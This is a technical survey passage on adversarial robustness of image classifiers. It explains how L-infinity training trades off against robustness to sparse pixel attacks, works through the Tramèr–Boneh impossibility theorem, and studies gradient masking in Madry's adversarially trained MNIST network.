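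Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, explain why L-infinity training removes weak features. They define the strength a of a feature as the average of its value times the label, after centring the feature midway between its two class averages. Near zero, a training step pushes a weight away from zero at a rate proportional to a, while the attack pulls it back at a rate proportional to the budget ε. Their theorem bounds the expected change, counted as positive when the weight grows, by

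$$\overline{g'}\,(a-\varepsilon)$$

where the first factor is never negative and is larger when the model makes more mistakes. With a budget of 0.1, the weight on a feature of strength 0.05 shrinks, and a small weight on a feature of strength 0.5 can grow. The theorem covers a single step of training, not the final weights, and it requires the feature to be independent of the others once the label is known.

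Under L2 training, the pull on a weight toward zero is proportional to the weight, so it weakens as the weight shrinks. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) reports that, for large samples, L-infinity training can set a weight to exactly zero with positive probability if its true value is zero. Training with an Lp budget for any p strictly between 1 and infinity cannot do this in the limit.

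### Even weights against sparse attackers

Designers of spam filters had already proposed spreading the weights evenly, so that a spammer would have to change more words. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) used the result of Xu and colleagues to explain when this works. The right penalty against an attacker with an L1 budget is on the largest absolute weight, which tends to make the weights equal in size. If the attacker has an L-infinity budget instead, the right penalty is on the sum of the absolute weights, which makes them sparse.

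They measure evenness with the ratio

$$E=\frac{\|w\|_1}{d\,\|w\|_\infty}$$

where d is the number of features. Classifier A scores 0.01 and classifier B scores 1. To balance sparsity against security, they also propose a penalty that combines the sum of the absolute weights with the largest one.

Demontis and colleagues tested five penalties on spam emails, described by the presence or absence of 200 words, and on PDF files, described by counts of 114 keywords. In both cases the attacker wanted to change as few features as possible. Detection held up best with the penalty on the largest weight. The combined penalty gave reasonable security and set many more weights to zero. On MNIST, the attacker wanted to pass off images of a 9 as an 8. The penalty on the largest weight and the combined penalty protected better against sparse attacks, while the standard L2 penalty did better against dense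 ones.

These experiments support the claim that sparse attackers exploit uneven weights. They are weaker evidence about L-infinity attackers, because the dense attacks had an L2 budget. The PDF results also show that evenness alone doesn't determine security. The classifier with the combined penalty had less even weights than the standard one but was more secure, because the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. A large weight is only a weakness if its feature can move in the harmful direction, so the k-coordinate formula multiplies each weight by how far its feature can move that way.

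### From weights to gradients in deep networks

A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but it does have a gradient at each image. If f is the score of the right label minus that of its closest rival, then for a small perturbation

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$$

and the worst-case fall in f is about ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The gradient takes the place of the weights, although it differs from image to image. The idea that this approximation explains a great deal goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who argued that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear functions.

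If the analogy holds, L-infinity training should reduce the sum of the absolute gradient entries and concentrate the gradient on fewer pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They let the amount of data and the number of hidden units grow while the attack budget shrinks to zero. In the limit, training selects from the most accurate classifiers one that minimizes

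$$\text{average of } \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \text{ over the data} \;+\; \alpha \times \text{a measure of complexity}$$

For a linear classifier, the first term is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The theorem covers a close variant of standard adversarial training, and it requires the usual penalty on the network's parameters to shrink along with the attack budget.

Lunk and colleagues also measured gradients in much deeper networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. L-infinity training reduced the sum of the gradient entries' absolute values and increased the share of entries below fixed thresholds. The gradients also became sparser by the Hoyer index, which, unlike that share, doesn't change when the whole gradient shrinks. Neither L2 training nor a stronger penalty on the parameters raised the Hoyer index, so the effect seems to come from the L-infinity ball rather than from robust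 training in general.

Other studies use the Gini index, a measure of income inequality. It is 0 when all entries have the same size and approaches 1 when only one of many entries is nonzero. It is 0.99 for classifier A and 0 for classifier B. Chalasani and colleagues applied it to attributions, which are estimates of how much each input contributed to a decision. Their main method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image to the actual one, then multiplies each entry by the corresponding difference between the two images. The table gives the increase in the index over ordinary training.

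| Data | Model | L-infinity training | L1 penalty on the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom records | Linear | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spam emails | Linear | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| MNIST | Deep | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Deep | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep | 0.08 | 0.02 |

For the linear models, L-infinity training and the penalty have nearly the same effect, as the theory predicts. For the deep networks, L-infinity training concentrates the attributions far more than the penalty does. The concentration therefore doesn't require sparse parameters, and the analogy between weights and gradients holds only for the gradient with respect to the image.

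Integrated gradients are an imperfect guide to sparse attacks because, with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, however much the score would change if an attacker turned it white. The plain gradient doesn't have this problem. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports the plain gradient's Gini index on 1,000 test images per dataset. L-infinity training raised it from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST, both with a budget of 0.1. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, but the budget there was 1/255.

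A Gini index of 0.68 is still far from classifier A's. A gradient with equal values on 32% of its entries and zeros elsewhere would have the same index, while an index of 0.49 would correspond to equal values on 51%. In such gradients, 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image would hold about 6% of the total after L-infinity training, compared with 4% after ordinary training. The values in real gradients vary more, so the 20 pixels with the largest values hold a larger share, but the comparison suggests a moderate shift.

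*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) provides less direct evidence. It looks for small sets of pixels that guarantee a network's decision even if the other pixels change slightly. An adversarially trained MNIST network tended to need smaller sets than an ordinary one. This is consistent with concentration, but a network that resists slight changes everywhere would need fewer fixed pixels even without concentration.

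The Gini and Hoyer indices also measure only how a gradient's total magnitude is divided among the pixels, but the strength of a sparse attack depends on the size of that total too. L-infinity training reduces the total, so the largest entries may shrink even as their share grows. Suppose the share of the 20 most sensitive pixels rises from 10% to 20% while the total falls to a quarter. To first order, changing those pixels by the same amount then has half as much effect as before. This may partly explain why L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks resist few-pixel attacks slightly better than undefended ones, even though their gradients are more concentrated.

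### Full pixel changes and the limits of the linear picture

The gradient describes the score only near the image, but a sparse attack changes individual pixels by large amounts, and the slope can change many times over that distance. The theorem of Lunk and colleagues is even more local, because it describes what happens as the budget shrinks to zero.

There is some evidence that networks stay close to linear over moderate distances. Tramèr and Boneh consider an attacker who uses a share β of an L1 budget and a share 1 − β of an L-infinity budget. Against a linear classifier, the damage is the average of the damage from the two pure attacks, weighted by β and 1 − β, so mixing never beats the better of the two. Their CIFAR-10 networks behaved similarly: they were as robust to mixed attacks as to an attacker who chose the better pure attack for each image. Networks that are roughly linear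 within the two balls would be expected to behave this way, but the result doesn't establish linearity for changes that take a few pixels to the ends of their range.

A linear approximation can misjudge the effect of a large change to a pixel. Suppose one unit in a network stays off until a certain pixel has brightened by 0.1, and then lowers the score of the right label in proportion to any further brightening. The gradient at the original image gives that pixel no weight through this unit, and an L-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03) never switches the unit on. A sparse attacker who turns the pixel white does. Conversely, a pixel with a steep gradient may lose its influence after a small change, so repainting it does far less damage than a linear estimate would give. Measurements on an L-infinity-trained network confirm that first-order predictions fail for full pixel changes.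 A network can therefore be vulnerable to sparse attacks without a concentrated gradient, and the pixels with the steepest gradients may not be the best ones for a sparse attacker to change.

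## One strong feature and many weak ones: a problem where no classifier resists both attacks

The trade-off between concentrated and even weights applies to linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might escape it. But Tramèr and Boneh describe a classification problem in which no classifier can resist both attacks. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had introduced the problem to show that high accuracy can conflict with L-infinity robustness.

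Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_0=\begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1)$$

The feature x₀ is strong because it alone gives the right label with probability p₀. The other features are weak. Each is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a tiny mean, η, in the direction of the label. Given the label, all the features are independent.

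Suppose d is 10,000, η is 0.02 and p₀ is 0.95. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

### What each attacker can afford

An attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.04 against the label, which moves the mean from 0.02 on the right side of zero to 0.02 on the wrong side. The weak features then look exactly like those of the opposite class. Changing x₀ from 1 to −1, or the reverse, does the same to the strong feature. The two changes have very different sizes:

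| Change | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift every weak feature by 0.04 | 0.04 | 4 | 400 | 10,000 |
| Flip x₀ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.04 can make only the shift, and an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can make only the flip. The contrast grows with the number of weak features. If η shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, which keeps the weak features equally informative as a group, the shift gets smaller in L-infinity and larger in L1, while its L2 size stays at 4.

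Three classifiers show the effect. The most accurate one possible takes the sign of 2.94x₀ plus 0.04 times the sum of the weak features.

| Classifier | No attack | Weak features shifted | x₀ flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Most accurate combination | 99.2% | 9.8% | 90.2% |

In every row, the two accuracies under attack add up to 100%. The attacker in the table flips x₀ on every example, even where x₀ was already wrong. A smarter attacker would leave those examples alone and reduce the first classifier's accuracy to 0%.

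No classifier can get more than 95% right under the dense attack. A shift of 0.02 is enough to centre every weak feature on zero for both labels, which leaves x₀ as the only source of information. A learner trained perfectly against this attack would therefore use x₀ alone. Its accuracy would be 95% under the dense attack and 5% when x₀ is flipped, compared with 9.8% and 90.2% for the most accurate classifier. Here L-infinity training greatly reduces sparse robustness by changing which features the classifier uses.

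Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training leads to this choice for linear classifiers with the hinge loss and weights of Euclidean length 1. Their theorem requires p₀ to be at most 0.975 and η to be at least 4/√d, twice the value used here. Minimizing the ordinary loss then gives over 99% accuracy on clean examples and less than 1% under the dense attack, while minimizing the adversarial loss gives an accuracy of p₀ on both. They also prove that any classifier with a clean error of δ has an accuracy of at most δp₀/(1 − p₀) under the dense attack. If p₀ is 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under the attack.

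Linear classifiers trained on MNIST behaved similarly. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave them none. Tsipras and colleagues also got a robust classifier without adversarial training, by restricting ordinary training to the well-correlated pixels.

### The theorem and its proof

Tramèr and Boneh call two kinds of perturbation mutually exclusive if every classifier does no better than guessing when its error rates under the two attacks are averaged. (Their formal threshold is one over the number of classes, which is the error rate of guessing only when there are two classes.) Their Theorem 1 states that, on this problem, L-infinity perturbations with a budget of 2η and L1 perturbations with a budget of 2 are mutually exclusive. For every classifier f,

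$$\tfrac12\big(R_\infty(f)+R_1(f)\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12$$

where the two terms are the error rates under the worst L-infinity and the worst L1 perturbation. A classifier that always answers +1 has an error rate of one half under both attacks, so it already achieves the best possible average.

The proof uses only the shift and the flip. Each of them reverses one part of the example and leaves the other part as it was:

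| True label | After the shift | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | x₀ from class +1, weak features from class −1 | x₀ from class −1, weak features from class +1 |
| −1 | x₀ from class −1, weak features from class +1 | x₀ from class +1, weak features from class −1 |

Only two mixed distributions appear in the table, and each appears once with either label. Let a be the probability that f answers +1 when x₀ comes from class +1 and the weak features from class −1. Let b be the probability that it answers +1 in the opposite case. Since both labels are equally likely, the accuracies are

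$$\text{after the shift: } \tfrac12 a+\tfrac12(1-b)\qquad\qquad \text{after the flip: } \tfrac12 b+\tfrac12(1-a)$$

These add up to 1, whatever a and b are. The worst perturbation within each budget lowers accuracy at least as much as the shift or the flip, so the two robust accuracies add up to at most 1 and the average error is at least one half.

The argument applies to any classifier f, regardless of how it works, how much data it learned from or how long it trained. If an attacker can make two examples from different classes indistinguishable, any classifier gets at most one of them right. In Tramèr and Boneh's version, the attacker does this with a dense change to an example of one class and a sparse change to an example of the other. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) describes this kind of proof in general form, and *Lower Bounds on Adversarial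 Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends such bounds to many classes and other measures of error.

The theorem is stated for L1, but the same proof covers an L0 attacker who can change one feature by up to 2, because the flip changes only one coordinate. This makes the result relevant to few-pixel attacks, where the attacker can also push a coordinate from one end of its range to the other.

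### What the proof requires

This result requires budgets large enough to reverse a whole group of features. If the L1 budget is below 1, the attacker can't change the sign of x₀, and the classifier that uses only x₀ keeps 95% accuracy under both attacks. If the L-infinity budget is 0.01 instead of 0.04, the sum of the weak features still has a mean of 100 in the right direction under the dense attack, and its sign is correct 84% of the time. Under the sparse attack, its sign is correct about 98% of the time.

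Independence matters because it lets each attack change its own part of the example without the rest revealing the change. If the noise in the weak features also depended on x₀, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend on each other, a classifier could detect that x₀ doesn't fit the rest of the example and correct for the flip. Similarly, a single recoloured pixel in a patch of blue sky is easy to spot because it doesn't match the pixels around it.

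The problem also has no features between the two extremes. If it had 101 more features, each equal to the label with probability 0.6 and to its opposite otherwise, a classifier could resist both attacks by rounding each of these features to +1 or −1 and taking a majority vote. Noise of 0.04 can't change the sign of any of them, and an attacker who can flip one feature changes only one of the 101 votes. The majority is right about 98% of the time under the dense attack and 97% when the attacker flips one vote. In a photograph, a high-contrast shape that covers a few hundred pixels might resist both attacks in the same way. The theorem's least realistic premise is probably that no such features exist.

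### Mixed attacks and a case where robustness is possible

Tramèr and Boneh also give a version of the problem in which a classifier can resist an attacker who picks the better of the two attacks for each example. They lower the L-infinity budget from 2η to 1.5η, raise the L1 budget from 2 to 3 and set p₀ to 0.977. With 10,000 weak features, the L-infinity budget is then 0.03 and their classifier is

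$$g(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(3\,\operatorname{sign}(x_0)+0.02\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i\Big)$$

The contribution of the weak features has a mean of 4 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 2. When x₀ is right, it adds 3 to the score for the correct label. The dense attack lowers the contribution of the weak features by 6. The sparse attack changes the 3 to −3, which also lowers the score by 6, and the rest of its budget has almost no effect on the weak features. The classifier is therefore correct under either attack if the weak features contribute at least slightly more than 3, which gives an accuracy of about 67% on these examples.

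The theorem in the paper states an error of at most 35% for 200 or more weak features. This is slightly too low for 200 features, where the error is closer to 37%. The discrepancy arises because the attacker in the proof changes x₀ by 2, when a change of just over 1 is enough to flip its sign.

Rounding x₀ to its sign is essential. In a linear classifier, the L1 attacker could use the whole budget to move x₀ from 1 to −2, and the damage would keep growing with the budget. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no linear classifier can do better than guessing here. Their proof uses the result noted earlier that, against a linear classifier, a mixed attack, which splits one budget between the two balls, never beats the better of the two pure attacks.

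For linear classifiers, the error rate under mixed attacks therefore equals the error rate under the union of the two balls, whatever the data. Croce and Hein's convex-hull argument gives the same result, since every mixed perturbation lies in the convex hull of the union.

With the altered budgets, a mixed attacker can use two-thirds of the L-infinity budget to centre the weak features on zero and one-third of the L1 budget to set x₀ to zero. The example then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can beat guessing. If a linear classifier can't beat guessing against mixed attacks, it can't beat guessing against the union either. The non-linear classifier g can beat guessing against the union, but not against mixed attacks.

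Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against both attacks. It classified 61.1% of images correctly when the attacker chose either L1 or L-infinity, and 58.0% when the attacker could also mix them, so it is closer to the linear case than to g.

Mixing is harmless to linear classifiers only because the attacker has to split one budget. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) argues that this limits the attacker unreasonably. It studies L-infinity noise combined with small rotations and shifts of the image, both at full strength. It proves that no linear classifier gets more than 50% right on the same distribution when a rotation is modelled as moving x₀ to another position. Combining dense and sparse changes is even more damaging in the original problem. With an L-infinity budget of 0.04 and a separate L1 budget of 2,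 the attacker can reverse all the features at once, so each example looks like one from the other class. The accuracy of the most accurate classifier then drops from 99.2% to 0.8%.

### Sparse attackers with larger budgets

Theorem 1 needs the attacker to change only one feature, by at most 2. Few-pixel attacks usually allow more changes, and some theoretical work places no limit on the size of each change. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) point out in *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* that without such a limit, an attacker can defeat any linear classifier by changing a single coordinate. This includes the classifier that sums the weak features, because the attacker can change one of them by several hundred.

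Their remedy is to drop the k largest and k smallest values and add up the rest, where k is the number of coordinates the attacker can change. They prove that the total under attack then differs from the original sum by at most 8k times the largest absolute value in the clean input. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the largest value is usually about 4, so changing one coordinate moves the total by at most about 32. The sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so the classifier is still right about 95% of the time.

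This protection has a limit. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), in *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, study a problem with only weak features, each with a mean proportional to 1/√d. As d grows, the truncated classifier loses no accuracy if the number of changed coordinates grows more slowly than √d, but no classifier does better than guessing if that number grows faster.

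In the attack behind the second half of this result, the attacker picks a small share of the weak features whose sign agrees with the label and replaces them with random values between −1 and 1. The share is just large enough that the weak features then have the same distribution for both labels. With η at 0.02, this changes only about 1.6% of the features, or 160 out of 10,000, and erasing x₀ takes one more change. A sparse attacker who can change about 200 coordinates can therefore defeat every classifier in this problem without dense noise.

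The earlier paper also has an example with one stronger feature among many weak ones. With d features, a classifier can withstand up to roughly the cube root of d changes if it keeps the stronger feature, and up to roughly the square root of d if it discards it. For 10,000 features, these limits are about 22 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Delgosha and colleagues explain that a more informative coordinate is also a more attractive target. The best defence against sparse changes can therefore discard the kind of feature that L-infinity training keeps.

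### From this problem to photographs

Tramèr and Boneh note that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesize that networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics of images, which share some properties with the strong and weak features.

The most important difference is probably that photographs of different classes rarely look alike, even after an attack. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance between images of different classes. In the CIFAR-10 training set, even the closest pair is 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the usual budget of 8/255. They prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes are separated by at least twice the budget. They measured only the images in the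 datasets, not every image that could occur, but found similar gaps between test and training images.

This result doesn't settle whether a classifier can resist dense and sparse attacks together. An L-infinity distance of 0.212 only means that at least one colour value differs by that much, and a sparse attacker can repaint that pixel. For sparse attacks, the number of differing pixels matters, and the L-infinity distance doesn't measure it. Photographs of different classes do, however, practically always differ in more pixels than a sparse attacker can change.

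Joint training results also suggest that one classifier can resist both kinds of perturbation on CIFAR-10, at least at the usual L1 and L-infinity budgets. Croce and Hein's jointly trained network classified nearly half of the images correctly under either attack, compared with 10% for guessing. Better attacks might lower these figures but are unlikely to bring them down to chance.

A network may be unable to learn a robust classifier even when one exists. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a problem in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning the robust one takes an amount of data that grows exponentially. In experiments on datasets such as CIFAR-10, they find that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance. They also find that the images vary only slightly along some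 directions that help ordinary classifiers generalize but don't help robust ones. These directions resemble the weak features, which gives that half of the model some support in real data.

There is less evidence for the other half of the model's account, in which ordinary training produces a classifier that resists the sparse attack and L-infinity training destroys this resistance. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network already fails almost completely when an attacker changes 10 pixels, and L-infinity-trained networks do slightly better even against 20. L-infinity training may still select features like the model's strong one, but ordinary networks evidently don't combine thousands of weak features in a way that protects them from a few changed pixels.

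## The MNIST model of Madry and colleagues: robust to dense noise, broken by a few pixels

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues released a handwritten-digit classifier that is the best-known case in which L-infinity training seemed to make a network more vulnerable to sparse attacks. The network is small enough to inspect weight by weight, and its weights show how it resists dense noise and why many attacks missed its weakness.

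The network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 1,024 units. A convolutional filter slides over the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. After ordinary training, the network classified 99.2% of test digits correctly, but a single gradient step with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 reduced this to 6.4%. Madry and colleagues then trained the network on 40-step PGD attacks with the same budget, about ten times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which ran 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

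Madry and colleagues also used PGD to test the network against large L2 perturbations, and its accuracy was good even at a budget of 4.5. If PGD had come close to finding the worst case, the network would have been robust far outside the L-infinity ball used in training.

### Early attacks from outside the ball

Mądry and colleagues invited others to break the network, but only with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit. Their attack searches for a valid image that minimizes

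$$c\,f(x+\delta)+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2$$

where f is low when a wrong label leads by a chosen margin, and the constants c and β set the weight of each goal. The L1 term favours changes to few pixels. They built the altered images on three undefended networks and then tried them on the defended one.

With a small margin, the attack fooled the defended network on 39.9% of 1,000 digits, compared with 4.9% without the L1 term. The successful changes had an average L1 size of 19, equivalent to turning 19 black pixels white. With a larger margin, the attack succeeded on 94.5%, at an average L1 size of 34. A corner of the L-infinity ball has an L1 size of 235, so the network withstood large changes spread over the image but was fooled by much smaller ones concentrated on fewer pixels.

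Training with a larger perturbation budget did not help. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network with a budget of 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35% on both clean and attacked digits. This is exactly the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so the network had probably learned to classify every image as a one.

Schott and colleagues looked for much smaller changes. Their Pointwise attack needs only the label that the network gives to each image:

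1. Turn random pixels black or white until the label is wrong.
2. Go through the changed pixels and restore each one to its original value if the label stays wrong without it.
3. Stop when restoring any remaining pixel would bring back the right label.

This attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0% by changing at most 12 pixels. For half of the digits, it needed four pixels or fewer, compared with nine for an undefended network.

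With an L2 budget of 1.5, every gradient-based attack left at least 88% of the digits correctly classified, but the Boundary attack left only 37%. The Boundary attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while the label stays wrong. It needed a median L2 change of 1.4, whereas the PGD tests of Mądry and colleagues had suggested a median above 5.

### The retrained network of Tramèr and Boneh

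Tramèr and Boneh trained the same architecture again and attacked it on 1,000 test digits. At each step, their L1 gradient attack changes several of the most sensitive pixels, skipping those already at the limit of their range. In the rows for all attacks, a digit counts as correct only if every attack with that budget failed on it.

| Attack | Undefended network | L-infinity-trained network |
|---|---|---|
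| L-infinity, budget 0.3, all attacks | 0.0% | 91.1% |
| L1, budget 10, gradient attack | 13.0% | 66.9% |
| L1, budget 10, Pointwise attack | 72.1% | 15.0% |
| L1, budget 10, all attacks | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| L2, budget 2, gradient descent | 11.0% | 78.1% |
| L2, budget 2, Boundary attack | 31.0% | 14.0% |
| L2, budget 2, all attacks | 8.5% | 11.3% |

An L1 budget of 10 is enough to turn ten black pixels white, and an L2 budget of 2 is enough for four. The gradient attacks do better than the gradient-free ones against the undefended network, as expected given their extra information, but worse against the L-infinity-trained network. Gradient attacks alone would have put the trained network's accuracy at 66.9% under L1 and 78.1% under L2, but its true accuracy is at most 12.1% and 11.3%.

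### Gradient masking and the threshold filters

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradient is flat or misleading, so attacks that follow it miss adversarial examples that exist. It usually shows up as the reversal in the table, where an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does.

The cause in this network lies in its first layer. Mądry and colleagues found that the network used only 3 of the 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so each filter simply rescales the image. The layer then subtracts a constant and applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Together, these steps pass on only the brightness above a threshold. Tramèr and Boneh give the approximate filters for one of the original networks, and the outputs follow directly:

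| Pixel value x | ReLU(0.6(x − 0.3)) | ReLU(1.34(x − 0.3)) | ReLU(0.86(x − 0.7)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 (black pixel after the largest L-infinity change) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (white) | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 (white pixel after the largest L-infinity change) | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 |

Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and most are black. L-infinity noise of 0.3 on the black background therefore has no effect on the three strong filters, but turning a black pixel white affects all three.

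This is how the filters mislead a gradient attack with an L1 or L2 budget:

1. The attack computes the gradient at the original image. For a black pixel, all three strong filters are off, and their slope is zero.
2. The only gradient at such a pixel comes from the remaining filters, whose weights are tiny. It contains no information about what would happen if the pixel became brighter than 0.3.
3. The attack uses this faint gradient to decide which pixels to change, so it spends much of its budget on pixels that matter little.
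4. If it raises an important pixel to 0.2, the strong filters stay off and the gradient still gives no reason to continue.

The loss is therefore flat with sudden jumps. Tramèr and Boneh plotted it around two digits and found that the gradient-free attack had succeeded in a direction at right angles to the one PGD had explored. Estimating the gradient numerically, from small changes to the pixels, doesn't solve the problem, because the loss itself is flat between the jumps. When Schott and colleagues tried this with L2 attacks, the network still classified at least 88% of the digits correctly.

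The L-infinity attack does not have this problem. It can't move a black pixel past 0.3, so the zero slope through the strong filters is correct for every change it can make to that pixel. White pixels can fall only to 0.7, where the first two filters are still on and the third is just switching off, so the gradient remains informative. PGD can follow a smooth, though rather flat, loss throughout the ball. Li and colleagues had suggested that the network defeats gradient attacks because its gradients are small. Tramèr and Boneh object that small gradients would hinder L-infinity attacks too, whereas the thresholds explain why only the other attacks fail.

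The thresholds also fit the network's behaviour just above the L-infinity budget of 0.3 used in training. Beyond that budget, an attacker can switch on the strong filters anywhere in the background. Mądry and colleagues saw the network's accuracy fall sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3, and Schott and colleagues found that a budget of 0.34 was enough to fool it on half of the digits.

Some gradient-based attacks can still work despite masking. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) describe one that they consider robust to it. The attack treats the network as linear at the current image, estimates where the label would change, and jumps there without a fixed step size. It then moves back towards the original image to make the change smaller. A small gradient makes the estimated boundary farther away, so the jump is long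 and may push pixels past a threshold, where the strong filters switch on and the gradient becomes useful. The attack also gives the same result if all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant, unlike PGD, because large scores can shrink the gradient of PGD's usual loss to almost nothing without changing any label.

### Fragility without the masking

Masking can hide a network's fragility from an attack, but it doesn't cause it. A few white pixels would fool this network even if nobody had run a gradient attack on it. The thresholds therefore explain why the weakness was hard to find better than they explain why it exists.

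Schott and colleagues trained an ordinary network on images in which every pixel had been rounded to black or white, and rounded the test images in the same way. Under L-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.3, this network classified 64% of digits correctly, compared with 0% for the same kind of network without rounding. With 12 changed pixels, it classified 38% correctly, twice as many as the network without rounding. A brightness threshold is thus compatible with better robustness to sparse attacks, at least as measured by the Pointwise attack.

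Thresholds don't account for all of the L-infinity robustness either. Mądry and colleagues tried to build the features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled it on every test digit. Adversarial training had also changed the network's later layers. The second layer had sparser weights with a wider range of values, and the output layer had biases that favoured some digits over others. Perhaps training had made the network less likely to predict digits that an attacker can easily imitate.

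L-infinity training may not have made the network more fragile than an undefended one, despite the L0 results. At 12 pixels, the L-infinity-trained network had 0% accuracy and the undefended network had 19%, but this comparison depends on the Pointwise attack, which works poorly on undefended networks. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, the Pointwise attack left the undefended network with 72.1% accuracy, while the gradient attack with the same L1 budget left it with 13.0%. Schott and colleagues used no gradient-based L0 attack, which might have reduced their undefended network's accuracy well below 19%. When each network faces all the L1 attacks, their accuracies are nearly equal, at 12.1% and 12.4%.

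Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, fooled the L-infinity-trained network more easily than the undefended one, with a median of 13.5 changed pixels compared with 44. L-infinity training apparently made the network more sensitive to isolated bright pixels, which its training attacks could never create. A worst-case attacker gains little from this sensitivity, because sparse attacks already fool the undefended network on most digits. The MNIST results are therefore stronger evidence that L-infinity training gives almost no protection against sparse attacks than that it increases vulnerability to them.

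### Training against three norms at once

The obvious remedy is to include L1 and L2 attacks in training, and Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions of this. The "max" version trains on whichever of the L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks raises the loss most on each digit, and the "avg" version trains on all three. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained only on attacks in that row's norm.

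| Test | "Max" | "Avg" | Trained on that norm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, budget 0.3 | 71.7% | 76.7% | 91.1% |
| L1, budget 10 | 62.6% | 53.9% | 78.5% |
| L2, budget 2 | 56.0% | 58.3% | 71.8% |
| Worst of the three for each digit | 52.4% | 49.9% | – |

A single network that matched all three specialists could reach 71.8% in the last row, but the best result was 52.4%, partly because of gradient masking. Both networks had again learned thresholds. Under L2, the "max" network classified 75.7% of digits correctly against projected gradient descent (PGD), but only 59.7% against the Boundary attack. Training had reduced the loss on the L2 adversarial examples that PGD could find, but others remained.

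This can happen because training uses the point that PGD finds, not the true worst case. A network can lower the loss at that point by resisting the attack or by masking, which makes PGD fail, and training does not distinguish between the two. A network that masks can even score better against a gradient attack than one trained to resist it. The L-infinity-trained network, trained without L2 attacks, classified 78.1% of digits correctly under L2 gradient descent, compared with 74.7% for the network trained on that attack. Under all L2 attacks, the L-infinity-trained network's accuracy was only 11.3%, compared with 71.8% for the other network.

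L2 training alone happened to produce real robustness, although thresholds would have given a lower training loss. When L-infinity attacks are added, thresholds also lower the loss on those attacks, so the network learns them, and they mask the gradient for the other two norms. Tramèr and Boneh use this result to correct the belief that training on a strong gradient attack avoids masking. PGD can be strong under the norm that led the network to learn thresholds and weak under another. They suggest training on gradient-free attacks or extending certified defences to several norms, but note that either would take a lot of computation.

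### Later results on MNIST

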